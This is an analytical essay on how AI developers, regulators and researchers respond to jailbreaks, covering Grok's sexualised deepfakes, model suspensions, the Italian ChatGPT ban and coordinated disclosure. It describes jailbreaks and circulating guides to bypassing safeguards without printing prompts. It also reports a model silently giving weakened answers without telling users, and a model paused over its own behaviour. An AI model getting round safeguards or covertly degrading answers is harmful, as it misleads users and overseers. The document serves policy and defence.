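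Users asked Grok to undress people in photos, mostly women but also some children, and to put them in sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total at about three million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI to analyse 20,000 images, classed 65% of them as sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

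The two estimates don't conflict, because the CCDH also counted men and children and covered 11 days instead of nine. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds. Of the images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still online on 15 January.

Most of these users probably didn't need a jailbreak, because the safeguards were weak. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". She cites a report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing serious harm had two or three people for most of 2025. X therefore had no earlier working safeguard to go back to.

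On 9 January, Grok began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. X holds subscribers' names and card details, and TechSpot reported that the presumption was that people X could identify would not misuse the feature. The restriction left a large gap, since anyone could still make the same images for free in the separate Grok app, which didn't post them publicly. Critics called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). However, a news report carried by LexisNexis noted fewer explicit deepfakes from Grok after the change.

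On 14 January X announced technical limits that were supposed to stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This capability gating applied to subscribers too.

### What Grok still produced

To measure how much abuse remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a person checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which users said they were the person pictured.

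Abuse had probably become much less common since early January, when the estimated share of sexualised images was 41% or more. The earlier estimates used a broader definition, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold. But Fontana and colleagues have no data of their own from before the restrictions, and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. Even if it did fall, nobody knows how much the paywall contributed, because the technical limits came five days later, the threat of prosecution was growing, and some users may have lost interest.

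About three-quarters of the remaining abusive conversations combined two or more kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. The technical limits were hard to get right because many of these changes look harmless one at a time. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend that safeguards assess the whole conversation, including the original photo and the finished image.

Later reports also found gaps. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the limits were circulating publicly. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). That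 is a very basic failure, because the safeguard did not have to infer the lack of consent.

### What regulators did

Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X introduced the paywall on the day of the deadline, which suggests the pressure had some effect. Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. It called the technical limits "a welcome development" but kept investigating what had gone wrong.

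The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, records bans on Grok in other countries, notably Malaysia, some of which ended after new safety measures. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator opened one on 3 February.

That same day, Ofcom (2026) said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person, unless the image is pornographic, and then the law requires only age checks. Ofcom therefore had little power over the part of Grok that X had left open to non-paying users. A law that took effect on 6 February partly closed this gap by making it illegal to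 create such images or ask for them, but it applies to the person who makes the request.

Ofcom used its own accounts to test Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. By mid-October it had not reached any findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, partly to speed it up. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle wrote that the European case was also undecided. She questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones.

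The company faces legal risk even without a ruling. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

### Whether a paywall reduces harm

In an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, Lefkowitz argues that the paid tier made money from the feature without dealing with the underlying risk. This is mostly right, but it leaves out the effect of the price. Many of the people who joined in during early January were probably following a fad, and even a small charge would have put some of them off. Each of these images is a harm, so having fewer of them is a benefit.

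The evidence that identifying people deters them is much weaker. Fontana and colleagues found 839 users behind abusive conversations. If X kept the paywall in place through March, all of them were paying subscribers, and they made their requests in public even though X could link their accounts to a payment card.

X could have used this information to ban people. Only 170 of the 839 users appeared more than once, but they accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each, which suggests that X was slow to ban even the worst offenders. Banning every user after their first case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations and will have missed other requests by the same people. The remaining 839 cases were each user's first in the sample,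 and X would have needed better limits on what Grok could produce to prevent them.

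## Suspending the model and the cost to those who depend on it

A developer that can't patch a jailbreak or contain it with restrictions can still take the model offline. This stops every jailbreak of that model at once, including unreported ones, and the developer doesn't need to understand how any of them work. But it also stops all other use of the model.

### Tay and Galactica

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and withdrew it after 16 hours because users had got it to post racist messages. In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing nonsense. Both episodes embarrassed the companies, but hardly anyone depended on either system. People used Tay for amusement, and scientists who had tried Galactica could go back to their earlier methods.

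A suspension does much more damage when other companies have built the model into their products. Suppose an accounting program sends every invoice to a model to extract the amounts. If the model goes offline, the program's users can't process invoices, even though most of them have never heard of the model's developer.

Fable 5 fell somewhere in between. Like Galactica, it had been public for only three days, but Anthropic sold it to businesses that already used its other models and could try the new one by changing a name in their software.

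### How a developer takes a model offline

Switching a model off is technically simple. Each request from a customer's program names a model, and the developer's servers stop accepting that name. The program then gets an error message, or the developer sends the request to a fallback model. An error stops the customer's product, but somebody notices. Rerouting keeps the product running, but the fallback model may format its answers differently or fail at a task the original could do, and the customer may not find out for days.

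The harder part is deciding to suspend the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree in advance on what would trigger a restriction or shutdown and who has the authority to order one. In their example, the company already has a plan for this kind of incident, and the manager of its security team takes the problem to the head of information security and arranges an emergency meeting. The plan matters because a developer has financial, legal and reputational reasons to wait. Without one, an engineer who has to persuade the sales department during an incident will probably lose valuable hours.

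In June a government letter triggered the shutdown, so Anthropic's own threshold for one didn't matter. Users lost Fable 5 within hours of the letter, so customers got no useful notice. Even when a developer acts on its own, it can't always give much warning, because announcing a shutdown for the next morning would invite attackers to use the jailbreak overnight. It can still email customers when it shuts the model down and tell them which model to use instead.

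Exempting critical users, such as hospitals and emergency services, greatly reduces the damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer contact any critical users it hasn't approved in advance to discuss other systems they could use. The June order didn't let Anthropic exempt foreign customers. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify citizenship. But the cloud companies that resell the model and the businesses that use it would also have had to check their own customers and employees.

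### Bringing the model back

A developer that suspends a model should decide early what would justify bringing it back. At a minimum, the repaired safeguards should pass the same tests as any other patch. An outside tester is especially useful here because the developer loses money every day the model is offline, so it has a reason to approve the repair too soon.

Restoring a model in stages limits the damage if the repair fails. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 before Fable 5, and restored Fable 5 on its own services before the cloud platforms. Starting with its own services lets a developer watch the new safeguards directly before other companies distribute the model, although Anthropic didn't give this as its reason.

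The restored model may also be less useful than the original. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had said about its new classifier. The biology complaints probably have little to do with the suspension, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests from the day Fable 5 launched. Many users had little time to notice this before the model was suspended.

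### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best evidence on what people lose when a model suddenly becomes unavailable comes from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked it on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns rather than misuse, and Italians didn't regain access until late that month. Programmers in nearby countries kept their access, so researchers could compare how much their work changed with how much Italian programmers' work did, and attribute the difference to the ban.

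Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first estimate of the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on programmers within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They tracked 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and 6,407 users in Austria and France. Users who listed an employer or other organisation normally had an average 2.4% chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, that chance fell by about half in Italy relative to the other countries. There was no significant effect over the next three working days.

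Kreitmeir and Raschky described this as a fall of around 50% in output, which was too strong. Releases are rare, and the three broader measures of activity didn't change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any of the four measures. So one of eight comparisons crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the ban had had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still have been about one in three.

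In June 2024, the two economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which supersedes the 50% figure. They studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They found no significant change in overall output. Their main measure was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

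Some effects did show up in the new version. The chance that a user resolved a reported bug or request on a given day fell by about a third. But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down. A study that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite found that 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. ChatGPT may also have simply been a distraction. The paper measures experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, which is crude because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

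Many Italians got around the ban. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that searches for virtual private networks (VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which make connections to the anonymity network Tor harder to block, rose by roughly a tenth. The 2024 version also reports a jump in the use of such tools. Programmers could also legally use alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology but that the ban didn't cover.

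A study of a longer period did find a loss. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italians' combined total of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4%, and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. After ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing each other's code increased by 9.6%.

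The two studies can both be right about overall output. Programmers may be active on as many days as before but get less done each day, and Kreitmeir and Raschky measured mainly active days. A problem that ChatGPT would have solved in an hour may also take more than four days to show up as missing code. The disagreement about beginners is harder to reconcile, because Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. Their longer study period makes that result somewhat more convincing, but neither study should be treated as conclusive.

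A loss of 6.4% over 20 working days is a little more than one day's work. But this is an average over all programmers, many of whom didn't use ChatGPT. If half of them did, the loss among users would be nearly 13%. Programmers rely on models much more in 2026 than they did a few months after ChatGPT's release, so losing all such tools would now cause a far larger loss of work. Losing one of several good models might still cause only a small loss.

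### What the Fable 5 suspension cost

Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, about five times as long as it had been available. Unlike the Italian ban, this suspension was worldwide, so users could not get around it with a VPN. But Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working.

In its statement, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is a poor measure of the damage because it counts the people who could use the model, not those who had come to need it. Forrester judged that the suspension probably had little effect on large companies, most of which had only tested Fable 5, if that, and hadn't built it into their products. Individual subscribers also had access, but at a considerably higher price. Forrester's judgement isn't based on usage figures, but it is plausible for a model that was three days old.

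The financial effect on Anthropic also seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared the forecasting company's predictions from before and after the shutdown:

| Forecast | Before the suspension | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly revenue rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a stock market listing before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
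| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch attributed the small rise in the middle estimate to SpaceX's successful listing, not to the suspension. Expected revenue didn't change because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, could run on models the order didn't cover. But the risk of a very bad outcome grew. When the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low estimate back to about $720 billion. Anthropic went public on 18 November, around four weeks earlier than the company had predicted in June, so the delay it had feared didn't happen.

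All of these are forecasts, and they concern Anthropic's owners more than its customers. The evidence on cyber defenders is mostly opinion. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the controls. These leaders know their own work, and the number who signed makes it likely that defenders valued the models. But the signatures don't show how many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed because of the suspension. Companies in Project Glasswing could estimate this by comparing how many vulnerabilities they found and fixed in the weeks before, during and after the suspension.

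Losing Mythos 5 probably hurt defenders more than losing Fable 5. Fable 5's safeguards already blocked searches for vulnerabilities, so it was mainly useful for fixing known flaws. Mythos 5 could also find new ones. The order named only these two models, and Anthropic said its others were unaffected. The older Mythos model that Glasswing partners had been using since April should have stayed available, which would have reduced the loss.

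### What attackers and defenders use instead

How much a suspension reduces misuse depends on what attackers can use instead. An attacker who moves from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 loses some capability, but FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It can't monitor another company's model, so it also loses the chance to catch the attacker.

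Legitimate users who leave during a suspension may not come back. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution can lose ground to competitors that take safety less seriously. If those competitors also have weaker safeguards, a suspension meant to reduce misuse can move customers and revenue to models that are easier to misuse.

Defenders often find it harder to switch models than attackers do. A bank's security team may need approval from its lawyers and purchasing department before it can show the bank's code to a new model, while a criminal needs none. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI "creates a massive imbalance at the worst possible time". He assumed that adversaries already had the newest models or slightly older ones almost as good.

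A weakness of this argument is that if slightly older models are almost as good for attackers, they are almost as good for defenders too, so neither side loses much. Suspension clearly disadvantages defenders only if they can't get an older model, or if they were getting more from the suspended model than attackers were. The second condition probably held for Mythos 5, since approved organisations could use its full abilities and an ordinary attacker couldn't get access. It is less clear whether it held for Fable 5, where the same safeguards applied to everyone.

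The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* quotes a related claim from the open letter's signatories, that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Losing the best models can hurt defenders even if the reported jailbreak was harmless, because the jailbreak gave access to only a small part of what the models can do, while the order took away all of it. But the signatories would have needed to know about any other bypasses reported to the government to be sure that there was no real risk.

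Defenders in other countries had more reason to complain, because the order was aimed at foreigners. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Helen Toner told the Financial Times, in the article The Irish Times reprinted, that allies were supposed to be using the technology for cyber defence at exactly that time. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

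Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, was more worried about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had established that American models "can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid the same punishment. At Anthropic, any such loss was temporary. Fable 5 came back with tighter limits on coding, but by September anyone could use its successor to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

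### Whether customers trust the supplier less

Anthropic warned investors that the suspension could have a lasting effect on its reputation. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the government could impose similar restrictions again, and that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers and investors, however they ended. The prospectus also warns of "material revenue losses", but that passage is about the government's actions in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so it isn't evidence of what the June suspension cost.

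A prospectus lists risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so this warning doesn't show that customers left. An analyst predicted in Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries. China has such models, but according to Fortune, Europe has "no real answer". A European company that no longer trusted American suppliers would therefore have had to use a weaker model or a Chinese one.

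A customer could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer or government can switch it off remotely. But the developer can't repair that copy's safeguards either. If enough customers respond to suspensions this way, developers and governments will be able to suspend or patch fewer models when a serious jailbreak does appear.

### What fallback plans and contracts can do

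Customers can prepare for a suspension in several ways, but each leaves part of the risk in place.

| Precaution | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | Easy to switch to, and would have worked in June | Fails if an order covers the whole company |
| A model from a different developer | Covers the loss of one supplier | Needs its own instructions and tests, and a similar order could cover it |
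| The same model through a cloud platform | Covers a breakdown of the developer's own service | Goes offline in a suspension too, and in July came back later |
| An open-weight model on the customer's computers | Nobody can withdraw it | Often weaker, and the customer has to maintain its safeguards |
| A contract that requires notice | Gives time to switch before a planned withdrawal | Gives way to an emergency or a government order |
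| A contract that provides refunds | Returns part of the price | Rarely makes up for lost business |

Forrester recommends a software layer that can send work to different models, with fallbacks that the customer has tested before needing them. A busy company is most likely to skip the testing. But two models that are good at the same task may still need different instructions, or one may return a date in a format that the rest of the program can't read. A company that discovers this during a suspension has no working fallback until it fixes the problem.

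A customer also has to know where it uses the model. Forrester suggests listing every process that depends on one particular model, including those that rely on it through software bought from others. Otherwise a company could move its own programs to a fallback and then find that a customer service system supplied by another firm has stopped working. Suppliers should be able to say which models they use and whether they have tested a fallback.

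Contracts are less useful in a case like Fable 5's. Forrester notes that a model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the contract or the supplier's competence, and that the law may forbid the supplier from warning its customers. The supplier must obey an export order even if its contract promises that the model will be available 99.9% of the time.

Developers and customers also want different things from their contracts. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to secure the right to restrict or suspend a model, so that fear of breaking a contract doesn't delay an urgent decision. Customers would prefer guaranteed access or compensation, but a developer that had to pay for every lost day would hesitate to shut down a dangerous model. One reasonable compromise is to let the developer suspend the model immediately but require it to then provide a suitable fallback, regular updates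 and a refund for the lost service. Customers whose work affects people's safety should negotiate any exemption beforehand, since a developer can't vet them properly during an emergency.

### Pausing an internal model and holding back new ones

OpenAI and Anthropic each took a step later in 2026 that resembled a suspension but cost existing customers much less.

In July OpenAI paused a model it was using internally, and later restored it for limited use. The pause was a response to the model's own behaviour, not a jailbreak, so a better misuse classifier would have been the wrong fix. Because the model was internal, pausing it also didn't break customers' products.

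On 30 November, Anthropic decided to hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Models already on sale, including Fable 5.2, remain available, so the decision doesn't interrupt anyone's work. The delay hurts defenders who could use a stronger model now, but customers don't have to rebuild anything. Anthropic can also change its filters much more freely before release than after thousands of companies have built products around the new model.

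The hold does nothing about jailbreaks of models already in use. It also doesn't bind other developers, so if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards in the meantime, attackers can use that one instead of waiting for Anthropic's.

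## Who is told, and when

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, several other groups have good reasons to want to know too. Other developers may have the same weakness in their own models, and users may notice that the model has started refusing ordinary work. But anyone who learns how the jailbreak works can use it. Software security has a long-standing compromise for this problem called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor an agreed time to fix it, and then publishes the details.

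### Deadlines in software security

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports from researchers to software vendors since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

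Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors longer. Its *90+30 policy* allows 90 days to release a fix, then another 30 for users to install it before the team publishes the details. If the vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, the team publishes them on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes them on day 90, although it may allow 14 more days for a fix that is nearly ready. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

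The deadlines exist because vendors were slow without them. Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, since updated) explains that its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, while attackers were finding many of the same flaws. By July 2025, the team had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of those flaws before a fix was available. Project Zero is judging its own policy, and vendors might have become faster anyway, but the improvement is large.

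A deadline lets everyone see who is late, but it doesn't guarantee a fix. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

That page is part of a trial that began in July 2025. Project Zero now announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, wrote that it should help companies that build other vendors' software into their own products, because they often don't know that a fix is coming. Companies that build products on an AI model are in a similar position.

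### The objection to silent patches

Some vendors fix a flaw without telling anyone, to avoid showing attackers where it was. Rapid7's *The Hidden Harm of Silent Patches* (2022) argues that this backfires. Every customer receives the patched program, and a skilled attacker can compare it with the old one to work out what changed. IT administrators don't have time to do that, so they can't judge how exposed they are when deciding which of many patches to install first. The vendor's future employees won't know about the flaw either, so they may reintroduce it.

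SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*, a 2026 column by former CISA official Tod Beardsley, adds that language models have made it easier to study patches. But Beardsley accepts a short delay in disclosure for software that runs on the vendor's own computers. Customers have nothing to install or decide, so withholding the details for a few days to a couple of weeks does little harm.

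### What carries over to AI models

Models like Fable 5 fit Beardsley's exception. The developer changes a classifier on its own servers, and the change protects everyone at once. An attacker can't compare the old classifier with the new one, but can resend a prompt that used to work and see that it no longer does. A silent patch therefore hides very little from people who already have the jailbreak, and mostly keeps the gap hidden from people who had never heard of it.

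Some customers, such as companies that run chatbots on the model, still have to decide whether to check if their own users exploited the jailbreak. Under a zero-retention contract, only the customer can do this, and it has to be told about the jailbreak to know what to search for.

Publishing a jailbreak technique is more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers in the short term, because its reports usually cover only one step of an attack and the rest takes a lot of skilled work. But someone who sees a jailbreak prompt online can often just copy it. The developer may also have no complete fix, and the original prompt gives attackers a good starting point for finding variants that still work.

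AI companies should therefore copy the deadline but change what researchers publish when it expires. A researcher could disclose that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it, but withhold the prompts. This would still embarrass a slow developer, which is much of why deadlines work. The deadline could probably also be shorter than 90 days. Anthropic patched Fable 5 in under three weeks, though it had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

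Project Zero also publishes the details of flaws that vendors decline to fix, on the grounds that a bug the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. If AI researchers did the same, a developer that rated a jailbreak CJS-0 would have to accept its publication, which would discourage careless low ratings. Before publishing, the researcher would need to test the jailbreak on other companies' models, since it might get much more dangerous output from them.

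### CERT/CC's two notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC tried ordinary coordinated disclosure on jailbreaks twice in early 2025. The first case went fairly smoothly. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), it notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January, exactly 45 days later. CERT/CC had reproduced the jailbreak itself. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies but still answered it. CERT/CC reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem by the time of publication, and a spokesperson thanked the person who found it.

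In the second case, one jailbreak worked on eight companies' services and another on seven, each with almost the same wording across services. The CERT Coordination Center notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to respond to the same weakness.

The centre wrote that various vendors had made statements and altered their services, but it shows a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "unknown", so their customers could learn from the note that a jailbreak had worked, but not whether it still did. A researcher says that a jailbreak, apparently one of the two, worked on Claude again in late 2026, after Anthropic had marked it resolved.

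A weakness in how CERT/CC's process handles jailbreaks is that customers of a hosted model depend on the developer to tell them whether a fix is installed, and most of these developers didn't. With ordinary software, customers can usually check the version number themselves.

### Bug bounties and safe harbour

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means asking it for things its terms of use forbid. Researchers therefore want a safe harbour, which is a promise that the company won't take legal action over research done in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends that AI companies run broad programmes for reporting flaws and give this protection to outsiders. It also calls for standard report forms and a better way to get each report to everyone the flaw affects.

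Anthropic's general bug bounty includes a safe harbour and a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the May 2026 version puts jailbreaks out of scope and gives an email address for reporting them instead, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour covers jailbreak research. In the same policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no date after which they can do so without it. Anthropic is stricter about flaws it finds in other companies' software, where its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy aims for publication after 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 days for the rest.

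For jailbreaks, Anthropic treats dangerous subjects differently. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, describe two arrangements:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic has to accept the researcher into a bounty programme. The researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's programme has similar terms.
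- For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, anyone can report through a programme that Anthropic launched on the bug bounty platform HackerOne when the model returned in July. It pays nothing, but it requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper think Anthropic opened the second programme because of pressure after the June suspension, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. They are probably right about the timing. There is still a reasonable argument for keeping the prompts and answers from biology jailbreaks more secret than those from cyber jailbreaks, because a developer can't recall instructions for making a pathogen once they are public. But that argument doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to say that a jailbreak existed and that the company took four months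 to fix it.

Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but give them nowhere to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

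Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains xAI's silence. The company's safety team was reportedly tiny that year, so perhaps nobody read the email.

Researchers can also stay silent because they fear the response. In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny withheld a claimed universal jailbreak, partly for fear that it would lead to bans on models. Outsiders can't check a claim like that, but the fear was reasonable, since Fable 5 had been taken offline a few weeks earlier over a much narrower finding. Keeping a universal jailbreak from the public is usually a good idea, but if researchers also stop telling developers because they expect a report to lead to a shutdown, the gaps stay open for anyone else who finds them. A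 government that wants to hear about jailbreaks has to respond in ways that don't make people regret reporting them.

### Telling other developers

The same jailbreak often works on several models, so a developer that fixes its own model without telling competitors may leave theirs open to the same attackers.

Security organisations disagree about how widely to share details of a vulnerability before publication. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose products aren't affected. By default, Project Zero tells only the vendor that has to write the fix. It has found that wider sharing leads to more leaks and slower patches, and that nobody applies consistent rules about who gets included.

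CERT/CC's approach suits jailbreaks better. Project Zero can usually identify the one vendor responsible for a piece of code, whereas nobody knows which models a jailbreak works on until somebody tries it. Leaks are still a risk, and a worse one when the secret is a prompt that works immediately. A coordinator can limit this risk by testing the prompt on each company's model and contacting only the companies whose models it works on.

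The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share this kind of information. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the agreement matters in practice. The agreement covers only members, so any other affected company has to find out some other way.

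The NDAs get in the way here too. A tester who finds that a jailbreak of one company's model also works on another's may not be allowed to warn the second company. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose explicit exceptions for telling other developers and governments. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse that would:

- accept reports all year and grade them by one standard;
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time;
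- set a limited period of secrecy while developers work on a fix;
- pay researchers, and publish statistics on how long each developer takes.

Part of this already exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would solve the problem of uneven notice that CERT/CC had in 2025, and take grading away from the developer whose safeguards failed. But it would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model, which thieves and intelligence agencies would want. Notifying governments at the same time as developers gives officials a finding before anyone has measured its severity. Something close to that happened with Amazon's finding in June. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of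 significant jailbreaks, and some laws also require reports. The notice should include a severity rating wherever possible, even a provisional one.

### Telling the user whose request is blocked

A developer can keep its safeguards secret from the people they affect. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5. The model openly switched to a weaker one for requests about cybersecurity and biology, but for requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

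A developer could use the same method against a jailbreak, though these limits were unrelated to one. AI researchers, including safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic, objected within hours, and the company apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead, and that customers' programs would receive a reason for each refusal.

Only three requests in 10,000 were affected, but nobody could tell which ones. Someone working on AI training who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't know whether the problem was hard for the model or the answer had been deliberately weakened. Silently weakening answers would be dangerous in cybersecurity. Suppose a bank asks a model to check its payment software, and a classifier mistakes the request for an attack and silently weakens the answer. The model finds no serious flaws, so the bank concludes that the software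 is safe. If the model had openly refused, the bank would have used another tool.

OpenAI had a similar problem four months earlier. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user said that OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user's log from 12 February showed that the older GPT-5.2 had answered. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, contains what appears to be the company's explanation. OpenAI was rerouting users because of its cybersecurity checks and planned to add notices to its coding apps to tell them. Business customers' programs would get an error message instead.

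This evidence is thin, since it comes from one log and a quotation in a forum post. But the two support each other, because a company has little reason to plan a notice that users already get. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page did warn that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals, but a general warning doesn't help someone work out why the answers they're getting have suddenly become worse.

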